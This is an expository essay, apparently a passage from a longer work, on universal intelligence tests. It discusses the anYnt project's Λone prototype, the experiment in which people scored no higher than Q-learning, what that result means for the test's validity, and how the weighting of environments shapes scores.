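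Asking more questions of the same type would not show whether a test measures intelligence or something correlated with it. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, gives the example of a model that does well on a legal benchmark. Its success might reflect general legal reasoning, an ability to answer questions about a given text, or familiarity with the patterns in a certain kind of exam. All three explanations fit every question on the benchmark. They imply different results only when a lawyer asks the model to find current sources, compare them and write a memo. Similarly, a perfect score on number series could reflect a general ability to find rules or knowledge of the rules that puzzle-writers like. To find out which, an examiner needs tasks on which the two would lead to different scores.

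## The experiment in which people did no better than a simple learning program

Sanghi's program could do well on IQ tests because Sanghi knew what kinds of question to expect. In 2010 and 2011 the anYnt project built a test that leaves less room for such preparation, because a computer generates each task at random. The researchers gave identical tasks to 20 people and to Q-learning, the simple table-based algorithm. This amounted to a known-groups comparison, since the researchers assumed that people are far more intelligent than Q-learning. A test that measured intelligence should therefore have given people much higher scores.

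### Cells, Good and Evil

The tasks come from an environment class called Λ (lambda), which Hernández-Orallo (2010) proposed in *A (hopefully) Unbiased Universal Environment Class for Measuring Intelligence*. Each environment is a directed graph, which is a set of cells joined by arrows. Each arrow stands for an action and points to the cell where that action leads. For example, action 1 might lead from cell 4 to cell 2 and from cell 2 to cell 5.

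The designers chose a network of freely joined cells over a square grid because a grid would have been more familiar. Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues explain in *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone* that people and many other animals have a built-in sense of direction that would help them on a grid, while a blind person might struggle. A programmer could also give a program ready-made routines for distance and movement, which would raise its score without making it more intelligent in general. In the network, nothing corresponds to left, right or straight ahead.

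In every cell of the network, one action must leave the agent where it is and at least one other must move it to a different cell. There must also be a route from every cell to every other cell. If an environment has only two actions, the cells must therefore form a ring.

Every environment contains the agent being tested and two special agents called Good and Evil. Good leaves a positive reward in each cell it visits and Evil leaves a negative one. In the full version of Λ, an uncollected reward halves at every step, so Good and Evil leave fading trails. The tested agent collects any reward in the cell it enters. It sees Good and Evil as two different symbols, but nobody tells it which is which.

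An environment can also contain other objects that may react to what the agent does. A master's thesis from the project, Insa Cabrera (2011), *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales*, works through an example with six cells in a row. Good and Evil repeatedly move three cells to the left and three to the right, but each stops if its next step would take it into a third object's cell. That object stays still until the tested agent enters its cell, then moves away. An agent that works this out can drive the object to where it permanently blocks Evil and leaves Good free to move.

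### Balanced environments

Λ meets the two requirements that Hernández-Orallo and Dowe had set for environments in a universal test. One is that an environment must be balanced, meaning that rewards lie between −1 and 1 and a random agent's expected total reward is 0.

Scores from unbalanced environments are hard to compare. Suppose random behaviour earns an average of 0.4 per step in a generous environment and −0.5 in a hostile one. An agent that scores 0.4 in the generous environment has shown no ability, while one that scores 0.1 in the hostile environment has shown a good deal. An average over both environments would depend on how generous they were as well as on the agent's ability. If random behaviour earns an average of 0 in every environment, a score of 0 always means that the agent did no better than chance.

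Λ achieves this balance through symmetry. Good and Evil run the same program, and only the tested agent can tell them apart. They start in randomly chosen cells, so every situation is as likely as the same situation with Good and Evil swapped. A random agent ignores what it sees and behaves the same way in both, so its expected gains and losses cancel out.

However, the symmetry can fail after the start. In a ring of cells, for example, Good and Evil might both step right when the tested agent shares a cell with either of them, and left otherwise. From some starting positions, the agent can then meet Evil but never Good. Hernández-Orallo therefore made Good and Evil swap places after a random number of steps, because a fixed number might coincide with a cycle in their behaviour, and the swap would then not restore the balance.

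### Reward-sensitive environments

The other requirement, reward sensitivity, is that an agent can always affect its rewards within a set number of steps, n. More exactly, after any sequence of actions a₁…aₖ there must be two continuations of the same length, b₁…bₘ and c₁…cₘ with m ≤ n, that lead to different total rewards.

This rules out dead ends, where an agent can get stuck in a heaven or a hell whatever it does next. All agents would score the same from then on, so the examiner would learn nothing from further testing.

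Researchers in reinforcement learning often make a stronger assumption, that an agent can always get from any situation to any other. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe thought this too restrictive. Many real situations offer no second chance, and an agent that always gets one has less reason to think before it acts. In a reward-sensitive environment, a mistake may permanently shut the agent out of the best region, as long as its actions still affect where it ends up.

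The proof for Λ depends on the rule that Good and Evil leave no reward in a cell while the tested agent is there. An agent that stays put therefore earns nothing from then on. But it can also reach every other cell, including those where Good and Evil are dropping rewards, so it can always choose between a total of 0 and some other total.

### What the prototype left out

The project's first working test, Λone, is much simpler than the theory behind it. In the theory, randomly generated programs in a Turing-complete language (one that can express any computation) determine the layout of the cells and the behaviour of every object. The prototype instead draws the number of actions and the arrows at random and checks that all the cells are connected. Good and Evil repeat a random list of actions, such as 201210200. They don't react to the tested agent, and there are no other objects.

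Hernández-Orallo had suggested that agents should see only part of their surroundings. In the prototype, they see every cell, what it contains and which cells they can move to, but they can't see the rewards. The prototype also drops the fading trails, so a reward lasts for a single step and an agent receives it only if it ends that step in the same cell as Good or Evil. To do well, the agent has to predict where Good will go next.

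The prototype also does not adapt its difficulty to the test-taker or account for speed. The researchers estimated an environment's complexity by describing it as a string of characters, compressing the string with an ordinary file-compression program and counting the characters in the compressed string. This count is a crude substitute for Kolmogorov complexity. They did not calculate Kt, the measure that combines program length and running time.

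One change undermined the proof of reward sensitivity. In the prototype, Good and Evil keep dropping rewards even when the tested agent is in their cell, so the agent can no longer guarantee itself a reward of 0 by staying where it is. Insa Cabrera fixed the proof by pointing out that the agent can still expect a reward of 0 if it starts moving at random.

### One exercise by hand

In a small example of the test, three cells form a ring. Action 0 keeps an agent in its cell, action 1 moves it from cell 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 or from 3 to 1, and action 2 moves it the opposite way. The tested agent starts in cell 3. Two other agents, Good and Evil, start in cells 1 and 2, and both repeat the actions 1, 0, 2. The tested agent scores 1 for meeting Good and −1 for meeting Evil. All three move at once, and for simplicity Good and Evil never swap places.

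| Step | Action of Good and Evil | Good's cell | Evil's cell | Agent's cell | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 1 | 2 | 3 | – |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 | +1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 | +1 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | +1 |

The agent begins by staying where it is, and Evil moves into its cell. It then tries cell 2, where Good happens to stay for a step, and earns its first reward. It stays there to try for another, but Good leaves and Evil arrives. At step 4 it follows Good to cell 1, which Good has just left. By now it has seen Good go from cell 1 to cell 2 twice, and it guesses that Good will again stay for one step and then go back. The guess is right, and from step 5 the agent can meet Good every time.

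After six steps the agent has 1 point, an average of about 0.17 per step. If the exercise lasts 20 steps and the agent makes no more mistakes, it finishes with 15 points and an average of 0.75. An agent that moves at random is equally likely to land on Good, on Evil or in the empty cell, so its expected average is 0. An agent that always moves to the cell where it last saw Good does hardly any better, because it earns 0, 1 and −1 in a repeating cycle.

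### Q-learning on its own

The project first tested programs. In *Evaluating a reinforcement learning algorithm with a general intelligence test*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2011) compared Q-learning with three agents that follow fixed rules and don't learn. One moves at random. The "trivial follower" moves to Good's cell if it observes Good in its own cell or a neighbouring one, and otherwise moves at random, avoiding Evil where possible. The "oracle" has access to Good's and Evil's next moves. It moves to Good's next cell if that cell is within reach, and otherwise to the reachable cell with the highest reward. It isn't perfect, because it looks only one step ahead.

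Q-learning treats each arrangement of the tested agent, Good and Evil as a separate state. With three cells there are 18 arrangements, because Good and Evil can't share a cell. If there are three actions, its table of state-action values has 54 entries. The researchers tried 20 values for each of Q-learning's two settings, α and γ, and ran each of the 400 combinations for 1,000 sessions of 10,000 steps, a total of four billion steps. They kept the best combination, α = 0.05 and γ = 0.35.

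They also rescaled the rewards to run from 0 to 2, and set every entry in the table to 2 at the start. The first time that an action leads to Good, its entry therefore changes from 2 to

0.95 · 2 + 0.05 · (2 + 0.35 · 2) = 2.035

provided that the entries for the next state are still at 2. An action that leads to an empty cell drops to 1.985, and one that leads to Evil drops to 1.935. If Q-learning always takes the action with the highest entry, it will repeat an action that has just worked and replace one that hasn't with something it has yet to try in that state. Its behaviour can thus begin to improve within a few steps, although the estimates themselves take much longer to settle.

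The table has no column for Good's place in its pattern. In the three-cell exercise, Good is in cell 2 and Evil in cell 3 after both step 1 and step 2. An agent in cell 2 with Good should stay there after step 1 and move to cell 1 after step 2, but Q-learning treats these as the same state. An agent that always makes the same move in the same state can meet Good at most twice in each run through the pattern. The convergence proof for Q-learning does not cover cases like this, because what happens next depends on the place in the pattern as well as on the state and the move.

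Insa-Cabrera and colleagues started with a single environment of eight cells and four actions, in which Good and Evil repeated the pattern 203210200. After 10,000 steps, the random agent's average reward was about 0, as expected. The trivial follower's was close to 0.5 and the oracle's was about 0.83. Q-learning improved slowly to about 0.625, so it had learned enough about the pattern to overtake the follower.

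They then generated 100 environments with three cells and 100 with nine, and the thesis adds 100 with six. The patterns were much longer, averaging about 100 actions. The agents ranked in the same order as in the single environment. Q-learning again took a long time to pass the follower, and it took longer when there were more cells. The follower did rather badly in the three-cell environments, where an agent that chases Good is more likely to run into Evil.

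To test whether harder environments led to lower scores, the researchers measured each environment's complexity by compressing its description and multiplying the compressed length by the length of the pattern. The description of the eight-cell environment was 119 characters long and compressed to 60. The pattern had nine actions, so the complexity was 60 × 9 = 540. Across the 300 environments, Q-learning's average reward fell clearly as complexity rose, while the average rewards of the random agent, the follower and the oracle hardly changed. A good measure of how hard an environment is to learn should give this result, because those three agents do not learn and so should not do worse when the pattern is more complicated.

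Insa Cabrera also put all four agents into the same environments together. The follower and the oracle did as well as before, but Q-learning did worse. The other agents' positions were now part of each state, so its table grew enormously, even though those agents had no effect on the rewards.

The test had placed four programs in a plausible order, and the learning program's scores varied with difficulty as expected. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues took these results as a sign that the approach was promising for evaluating one kind of system, but they did not yet know whether it could measure different kinds of system on the same scale.

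### How people and Q-learning took the same test

*Comparing humans and AI agents* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues, 2011) reports on an experiment with 20 doctoral students, researchers and teachers from a university department, aged 20 to 50. The thesis notes that such a group is probably more intellectually able, on average, than the general population.

Each person took a test of seven exercises, the first with three cells and the last with nine. The exercises lasted 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 steps, or 350 in all, which would take about 23 minutes at an estimated four seconds per action. The pattern that Good and Evil followed was on average as long as the number of cells, so about three actions in the first exercise and nine in the last. The exercises were meant to be long enough for people to discover the pattern and then use it.

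Q-learning took the same 20 tests, with the same cells, arrows and patterns. It took them separately so that people wouldn't have another moving agent to keep track of. It used the values of α and γ that had worked best in the four billion steps of tuning. Its sessions were far shorter than the 10,000 steps of the earlier experiments. In an exercise with nine cells, the agent, Good and Evil can be arranged in 648 ways, and an agent can see at most about an eighth of them in 80 steps. Unlike the people, Q-learning remembered nothing from earlier exercises.

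The human participants saw a row of coloured squares and clicked on the one they wanted to move to. Squares within reach had thicker borders. A circle stood for the participant. Good and Evil were plain shapes, such as a star and a diamond, because a symbol like a skull and crossbones for Evil would have given people information that Q-learning did not have. After each move, an upward arrow in a green circle indicated a positive reward, a downward arrow in a red circle a negative one, and a small square in a grey circle no reward. The designers avoided ticks and crosses because a move that earns a negative reward may still be the best one available if it brings the participant closer to better rewards.

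The screen did not show a running total. Insa Cabrera reasoned that a low total might discourage some people and motivate others, and that a high one might make some people relax, so showing it would make scores partly reflect personality. In any given exercise, everyone saw the same colours and the same symbols for Good and Evil, to keep conditions the same.

Participants received only the instructions thought necessary. They were told that the test consisted of interactive exercises, that they should collect as many positive rewards as possible, that their speed was not being measured, and which symbol represented them. They had to find out for themselves what the other two symbols did.

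### The scores

Q-learning had a mean reward of 0.259 (standard deviation 0.122), and people had a mean of 0.237 (standard deviation 0.150). Both did better than random behaviour, which has an expected score of 0.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues used an analysis of variance (ANOVA) to check whether the difference could be due to chance. ANOVA produces a ratio, F, that compares the difference between groups with the variation expected by chance. Values around 1 or below give no sign of a real difference. For people and Q-learning, F(1, 19) was 0.461 (p = 0.506), so a gap at least this large would occur about half the time even if both were equally good at the test.

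Even with a sample of only 20, the result limits how far ahead people could have been. With two groups, F is the square of the t statistic, so t is about 0.68. Q-learning's lead of 0.022 therefore has a standard error of about 0.032 and a 95% confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.09. The data are compatible with a small advantage for either side, but hard to reconcile with people being ahead by 0.1 or more. For comparison, the perfect predictor in the three-cell exercise ends up with 0.75 on the same scale.

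The number of cells made no significant difference either (F(6, 114) = 0.401, p = 0.877). Mean rewards stayed between about 0.2 and 0.3 from the smallest exercise to the largest. The difference between people and Q-learning also did not vary significantly with size (F(6, 114) = 0.693, p = 0.656). Scores were closer together in the larger exercises, which the researchers attributed to the greater number of steps.

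Both people and Q-learning tended to earn lower rewards on more complex exercises. This time the researchers measured complexity by compressing only the pattern, without the layout of the cells. One pattern of 26 actions, for example, compressed to 19 characters. Over the 140 exercises, the correlation between complexity and reward was −0.444 for Q-learning and −0.257 for people, both statistically significant. Squared, these correlations mean that complexity accounted for about 20% of the variation in Q-learning's rewards and about 7% of the variation in people's.

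The researchers also calculated the correlations separately for each exercise, with 20 results in each:

| Cells | Steps | Correlation for Q-learning | Correlation for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | −0.612 | −0.474 |
| 4 | 30 | −0.538 | −0.134 |
| 5 | 40 | −0.526 | −0.367 |
| 6 | 50 | −0.403 | −0.515 |
| 7 | 60 | −0.442 | −0.282 |
| 8 | 70 | −0.387 | −0.189 |
| 9 | 80 | −0.465 | −0.146 |

All seven correlations for Q-learning were significant at the 5% level, but for people only the correlations for the exercises with three and six cells were significant. With so few results per exercise, the differences between neighbouring rows probably mean little. The signs are more informative, because every correlation is negative for both Q-learning and people.

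Insa-Cabrera and colleagues wrote that the scores failed to represent the real difference between people and Q-learning, which they did not consider very intelligent.

### What the participants said

After the test, the participants filled in a questionnaire about their motivation, their strategies and the interface. Insa Cabrera reports that most of them found the test motivating but rather difficult, and that they generally attributed their low scores to the difficulty.

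Most participants admitted that they had not understood how the exercises worked until about halfway through, and had mostly moved at random before then. The great majority eventually noticed that two other agents were responsible for the rewards and that each moved in a pattern. By then the patterns were getting longer, and participants found them hard to memorise. Nobody discovered that Good and Evil followed the same pattern, or that chance sometimes affected their moves.

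Most participants thought the screen was well designed and gave them the information they needed. Their one complaint was about the colours of the cells, which were unrelated to the rewards. People had spent some effort trying to work out what they meant, and Insa Cabrera thought participants might have scored higher without the colours.

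## What the failed comparison shows about the test

On identical exercises, people averaged 0.237 and Q-learning 0.259. Turning this result into a criticism of the test takes an argument with three premises:

1. People are more intelligent than Q-learning.
2. A valid universal test would give people higher scores than Q-learning.
3. This test did not give people higher scores.
4. So it is not a valid universal test.

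The logic is sound, and Insa-Cabrera and colleagues accept the conclusion. They add that a test may be valid for people and for machines separately and still be useless for placing both on one scale. This test has not been shown to be valid even for people, since they report no comparison of the participants' scores with an IQ test or any other measure. The argument's premises are also less certain than they look.

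### Are people more intelligent than Q-learning?

Insa Cabrera concedes that the scores cannot settle which of the two is more intelligent, but then assumes that people are far superior. Universal tests were supposed to replace judgements of this kind, even those most readers share, and Legg and Hutter themselves were unsure how people would compare with learning algorithms on Υ. Besold and colleagues point out that psychologists based both their concept of intelligence and their tests on people, the standard example. Anyone who rejects IQ tests as too human-centred should also be uneasy about relying on a ranking that comes from treating people as the standard.

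Insa Cabrera gives some grounds for the ranking. People see how a new problem resembles an old one, find a workable strategy after a few attempts, and cooperate. These are good reasons to call people intelligent, but Insa Cabrera found them by asking what has made people successful. The same question about Q-learning would produce a list that began with perfect memory and the ability to repeat a task without tiring.

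A better argument, which needs no list, is that a person can carry out Q-learning with pencil and paper. Each step takes one line of arithmetic and a look at a few stored numbers, so at a minute per step, the test's 350 steps would take just under six hours. The person would score about as well as Q-learning. But Q-learning cannot adopt a person's methods, such as guessing that a sequence of moves is about to repeat. People can therefore do whatever Q-learning can, at least in an environment that waits for them, and much more.

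This shows that people have the wider range of abilities, which is enough for the first premise on most ordinary meanings of intelligence. It is not enough on Legg and Hutter's definition, because Υ depends on what an agent actually does in an environment, and none of the participants ran Q-learning by hand.

### Where and when a gap should appear

A universal score is an average over many environments, so people could be well ahead overall and still tie with Q-learning in some of them. Nobody would expect a person to beat it at finding out which of two buttons gives a reward more often. A tie is therefore an objection to a test only if it is in the total score and the examiner interprets that total as general intelligence. The seven exercises in Λone differed in size, but the task in all of them was to anticipate a repeating sequence of moves in a small network. The scores may measure that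 ability well, but it would be a mistake to call it intelligence.

Twenty-three minutes may also be too short. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes a different test, which uses randomly generated programs in a very simple programming language as environments. Legg and Veness gave it only to programs, including Q-learning and MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of the ideal agent AIXI. In sessions of 100,000 steps the agents finished in the expected order, with MC-AIXI first. In shorter sessions every learning agent scored lower, and MC-AIXI no longer ranked first. Legg and Veness think that its complex model of the world is slow to learn but the most powerful in the end. They tried to modify MC-AIXI to do equally well in short sessions and failed. If a short session can fail to show one program's advantage over another, it can presumably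 also fail to show a person's advantage over a program.

It is hard to say whether longer exercises would have helped people. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues suspected that they might help Q-learning more, because it needs many steps to converge and because the participants found some of the patterns very difficult. But Q-learning also has a limit in this test that people don't have. In the three-cell exercise, it can't meet Good on more than two steps out of three, however much it practises, while a person who has memorised the three moves can meet Good every time. A person with a notebook ought to overtake Q-learning over thousands of steps, but the outcome is much less certain over 80 steps without a notebook.

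### How large a human advantage the results allow

The third premise equates a non-significant difference with a tie. An experiment with 20 people can easily miss a small difference, and the 95% interval for Q-learning's lead runs from about −0.05 to 0.09. At the lower end, people would be ahead by almost 0.05, about a fifth of their average score. The third premise is therefore unproven, but the results do count against a large human advantage. If people's true lead were 0.1, the observed result would be nearly four standard errors from the true value.

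A gap of 0.05 might represent a large difference in intelligence, since nobody knows how to convert rewards into units of intelligence. A ceiling on the scores could make a large difference look small, but there was plenty of room above 0.24. In the eight-cell environment that Insa-Cabrera and colleagues had used earlier, the oracle reached about 0.83, and Q-learning finished about 0.125 ahead of the trivial follower. That gap between two simple programs is more than twice the largest human lead inside the interval. The comparison is rough because those sessions were much longer, but it would be odd for a scale of intelligence to place people closer to Q-learning than Q-learning is to a rule for chasing Good.

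The argument therefore works better if the second premise says that a valid test would put people far ahead, and the third says that this test did not. A defender could still reply that people do lead, but only in rare environments. If people lead by 0.5 in rich environments that carry 1% of a test's weight, and tie everywhere else, their overall lead is 0.005. In this experiment the differences between paired scores had a standard deviation of about 0.145. With that much variation, it would take some 6,600 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the lead, so the test would be almost useless for showing that people are ahead, even though it would rank them correctly.

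Insa-Cabrera and colleagues do not report scores for the follower or the oracle on the 20 tests that people took. If the follower had also averaged about 0.25, people and Q-learning would seem to have learned little more than to chase Good. If it had averaged close to 0, both had learned something that the follower lacks. Without these scores, we can't tell whether Q-learning did surprisingly well or people did surprisingly badly, which would need different explanations.

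### What may have distorted the scores

Some of the explanations involve what Messick called construct-irrelevant variance, meaning score differences unrelated to the trait being measured. Q-learning's settings are an obvious candidate, because the researchers chose α and γ after billions of steps in environments of the same general kind, while people had no practice. The benefit may have been modest, because the tuning sessions lasted 10,000 steps, whereas the exercises lasted 20 to 80.

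The starting entries of 2 may have mattered more, because they push the algorithm to try something else after a move to an empty cell. If the entries had started at 0, such a move, worth 1 on the rescaled rewards, would have raised its entry to

0.95 · 0 + 0.05 · (1 + 0.35 · 0) = 0.05

An algorithm that always takes the highest entry would then have repeated that move whenever it returned to the same state, and might never have looked for Good. People had similar help, since the instructions told them to collect positive rewards. But the example shows how much a simple program's score can depend on a choice somebody made for it.

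The interfaces were less fair than they seem. Insa Cabrera found the environment's standard observations unsuitable for Q-learning and wrote a shorter description for it. In this description, 101|000|010 means that Good and the tested agent are in the first cell, the second is empty and Evil is in the third. It leaves out the map of available moves, which a table of states does not need. People, meanwhile, saw squares with irrelevant colours added and wasted effort looking for a meaning in the colours.

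Pace is a weaker explanation, because people could think for as long as they liked before each click. Their late understanding of the exercises also explains less than it seems to. Their average rewards were well above 0 even in the early exercises, when most of them thought they were moving largely at random. Insa Cabrera infers that the rewards were already influencing their choices, so they had apparently learned more than they could describe.

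Memory is harder to classify. The participants struggled to remember the longer patterns, while Q-learning never forgets an entry in its table. An agent that forgets earns less reward, which makes it less intelligent by Legg and Hutter's definition. But someone who thinks intelligence lies in discovering a pattern would consider the ability to remember nine arbitrary moves irrelevant, and would let people take notes.

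### What the exercises left out

The other explanations concern construct under-representation. In their 2012 account of Λone, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues suggest that the environments were simple enough for a learning algorithm to store all their states with partial success. The nine-cell exercise has 648 possible arrangements of the agent, Good and Evil, but it may produce far fewer. If Good and Evil finish a nine-move pattern where they started, the two of them go through at most nine arrangements. The agent can be in any of nine cells, so there are at most 81 states.

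Irrelevant objects would destroy this advantage, as the fall in Q-learning's score when other agents were present suggests. In a nine-cell environment, three extra agents that can each be in any cell multiply the 648 arrangements by 9³, to 472,392. People might ignore the extra agents, but they did not take that version of the test, and their trouble with the colours is a reason to be cautious about assuming they would. People also did not significantly gain on Q-learning as the number of possible arrangements rose from 18 in the smallest exercise to 648 in the largest, which is evidence against this explanation.

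Another suggestion in the 2012 account is that people could not build on what they had learned, because each exercise was independent of the last. They could carry over a general understanding of how the exercises worked, but not a layout or a pattern. If that understanding helped, people should have pulled ahead in the later exercises. They did not, but the later exercises were also larger and had longer patterns, so the added difficulty might have cancelled out the benefit of practice. Presenting the exercises in random order would have separated the two effects.

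Good and Evil also did not react to the tested agent, so it could gain nothing by setting a trap, blocking a route or working out what another agent wanted. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues regard this lack of rich interaction as a more fundamental problem than the sample size. Objects that react would not necessarily make Q-learning do worse than people, however, because it can learn to exploit a reaction by trial and error if the situation comes up often enough. Such objects would favour people mainly when exploiting a reaction takes several steps and there is little time to discover them by chance.

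Legg and Veness suspect instead that the environments have a simple random structure that suits algorithms better than people. This is plausible because the program that made the patterns drew every action independently, so patterns such as 201210200 usually contain no rule to discover. People had to memorise them and could make little use of their ability to find rules. Q-learning doesn't use rules within a pattern, so their absence didn't affect its performance.

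The correlations with complexity do not settle whether people used regularities more than Q-learning did. If people had, we might expect their rewards to fall more steeply as the patterns became harder to compress, but they fell less steeply. However, an ordinary compression program can do little to shorten a string of three to nine characters, so the complexity figures probably reflect the length of the pattern more than its regularity.

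An examiner could distinguish these explanations by changing one feature of the experiment at a time:

| Change | Explanation under test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Tune Q-learning on unrelated tasks | Favourable settings | Q-learning's score falls |
| Make all the squares the same colour | Distracting interface | People's scores rise |
| Let people take notes | Burden on memory | People's scores rise, especially with long patterns |
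| Add objects that do not affect rewards | Table small enough to fill | Q-learning loses more than people do |
| Let later exercises reuse earlier layouts and patterns, and let Q-learning keep its table | No reuse of learning | People pull ahead as the test goes on |
| Make Good and Evil react to the tested agent | No interaction | People pull ahead within a short session |
| Use patterns that follow a rule, such as 120021, where the second half reverses the first | Random patterns suit algorithms | People's scores rise and Q-learning's hardly change |

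Several of these results could occur together, and some of the changes might make no difference. If people's scores rose sharply on plain squares, the interface would be the problem and the exercises themselves might be acceptable. If people and Q-learning scored differently only on richer exercises, improving the interface would not have been enough to fix the test.

### Can one test suit every test-taker?

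Even a perfect set of exercises needs an interface, and a score on a universal test always depends on it to some extent. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo show an exercise from this test both as a string of characters and as the picture that people saw. The information is the same, but they expect people to do much better with the picture. Their solution is to define an agent's score as the best it achieves under any suitable configuration:

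U(π) = max T(π, θ)

T is the agent's result given unlimited testing time, and θ is a configuration, which covers the timing of the test and how detailed the information the agent receives is. The maximum runs over all configurations the examiner is willing to consider.

The timing alone can be set in many ways. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo distinguish the time an agent has to respond from the time it can see the information. The chimpanzee Ayumu could note the positions of the numbers 1 to 9 in 60 milliseconds, while many people struggle to take in even one that fast. A test with such a short display would rank Ayumu above most people, and a longer display might reverse the order. Plants, if they have cognitive abilities at all, would need a far slower test than any animal. Insa Cabrera wants to measure speed of learning by the number of interactions, which removes the advantage of a faster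 processor but leaves open how long a person should have to study each screen.

If the true score is a maximum, a score from a single interface is probably too low. The averages for people and Q-learning then estimate only lower limits, and we cannot tell from those which maximum is higher. Testing a thousand more people with the same coloured squares would make the averages more precise but would not solve this problem.

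An examiner who searches for better interfaces can never be sure of having found the best one, because there are infinitely many to try. A long search also gives the test-taker practice, so a rising score may reflect training rather than a better interface. Researchers can avoid this with Q-learning by clearing its table after each attempt, but they can't erase what a person has learned.

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo describe five levels of universality, based on what the examiner knows in advance, and expect tests to become less reliable, less efficient and probably less valid as the examiner knows less. At the easiest level, the examiner knows which agent to test, what rewards it responds to, how to communicate with it, and at what speed and level of detail. At the hardest, the examiner must first discover whether there is an agent to test. The comparison of people with Q-learning belongs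 at or near the easiest level, since the researchers could talk to the people and read the program. A test that has trouble at this level is unlikely to do better with an unfamiliar animal or an unknown program on the internet.

### Where the fault might lie

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo take the result to indicate that the prototype "does not measure intelligence properly". They do not think it counts against Λone's universality, since both people and a program could take the test. Their verdict on the prototype is reasonable, but it leaves open how much of the failure is due to the theory.

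The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment never tests a hypothesis in isolation. Here, the prediction that people would score much higher depended at least on the assumptions that Υ captures intelligence and that Λone estimates Υ well, and on side assumptions about the interface, the settings and the length of the exercises. If the prediction fails, at least one of these assumptions is false, but the failure does not show which.

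The failed comparison can still change how much confidence each assumption deserves. Suppose that, before the experiment, someone is 90% confident in the definition, 50% confident in the test as an estimate of it and 70% confident in the side assumptions, and regards the three as independent. Suppose also that the prediction could not fail if all three were true, and that otherwise failure is equally likely whichever of them are false. After the failure, confidence in the definition falls to 85%, in the side assumptions to 56% and in the test to 27%. The numbers are invented, but in general confidence falls most in the assumption that was most doubtful to begin with. Λone simplified the theory a great deal, so there was already good reason to doubt the test as an estimate of the definition.

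The researchers disagree about how much of the failure is due to the definition. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues suspect the universal distribution, which gives most of its weight to simple environments and which Λone was supposed to follow. If they are right, Υ has the same problem. Legg and Veness reply in effect that Λone did not closely approximate Υ, because it did not draw its environments from a language that can express any computation. On that view, the result provides little evidence about the definition.

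Blaming the prototype could protect the theory from any result. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues want new distributions that favour environments in which intelligence can show its full potential, but designers may identify those environments by how well people do in them. If they keep changing the exercises until people beat Q-learning, that result will not be evidence that the test is valid, because they will have designed the test to produce it. To show that it is valid, they would need to predict the scores of test-takers that played no part in the design. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues proposed testing children, apes and other algorithms, including MC-AIXI, and any of these could provide such a check if the designers committed to a ranking beforehand.

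## How the choice and weighting of environments shapes the score

The 2^(−K) weights, which the designers of Λone suspected of spoiling their test, can decide which of two agents ranks higher. For example, a test could have two environments, one with a complexity of 2 bits and so a weight of 1/4, and the other with a complexity of 5 bits and a weight of 1/32.

| | Reward in the 2-bit environment | Reward in the 5-bit environment | Score with weights 2^(−K) | Score with equal weights |
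|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.45 |
| Agent B | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.181 | 0.80 |

Agent A scores higher overall although it fails completely in the second, more complex environment, where agent B is perfect. B's perfect performance there adds only 1/32, or about 0.031, to its score, while A's lead in the simple environment is worth 0.3 × 1/4 = 0.075. B would win if the simple environment counted less than 3⅓ times as much as the complex one, but under 2^(−K) it counts eight times as much. The agents behave the same under either weighting, so which of them is "more intelligent" depends on whether there is a good reason for the weights.

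### The case for favouring simple environments

An agent that has seen only a little of its environment has to guess the rest, and Legg and Hutter argue that it should follow Occam's razor and prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits what it has seen. They illustrate this with a game in which someone lays twenty ten-dollar notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" A player who answers yes gets the note, and one who answers no loses it. By the thirteenth note any sensible player answers yes every time, but the questioner has decided to shoot anyone who answers yes to that one. Only a player who hasn't noticed the pattern is likely to survive. Legg and Hutter conclude that a test should reward the sensible guess on average, even if it sometimes ends badly, and giving simple environments more weight does this.

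The halving for each extra bit comes from treating a program as a series of coin tosses. Ten tosses have one chance in 1,024 of producing a particular 10-bit program. This is a natural choice, but Occam's razor does not require it. Weights of 4^(−K) would also favour simplicity, and much more strongly.

Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, reject the appeal to Occam's razor. They know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler environments are more likely to be true, and they note that people differ enormously in what they call simple. They accept that simplicity can matter in choosing an algorithm, for practical reasons such as computing time, but this does not make the world simple. Their objection is good if 2^(−K) is supposed to be the probability of meeting an environment. It has less force if 2^(−K) is a marking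 scheme designed to reward a kind of reasoning that people already regard as intelligent, but the weights then express an opinion about intelligence that others may not share.

In *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, Hibbard raises a different objection, which is that longer programs arguably deserve more weight in an intelligence test because they pose harder questions, much as harder exam questions often carry more marks. An agent looking for a program to explain its observations should prefer a short one, but an intelligence test uses programs as questions rather than as answers. Hibbard kept this argument in the paper although its reviewers discouraged it.

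Giving more weight to complex environments is reasonable, but it raises two complications. First, a complex environment is not always difficult. Legg and Hutter describe one with an intricate structure that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests*, therefore considers weighting tasks by the complexity of an acceptable solution instead. Second, the weights must have a finite sum, so only a finite number of environments can have a weight above any given positive level. A designer could let the weights rise up to a complexity of, for example, 30 bits, but they must eventually fall.

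### Why no weighting is neutral

A designer cannot avoid this argument by weighting all environments equally. Equal weights are possible only with finitely many environments, and even then they are useless, because all search algorithms perform equally well on average over all finite problems. David Wolpert and William Macready published this result, known as the "no free lunch" theorem, in 1997.

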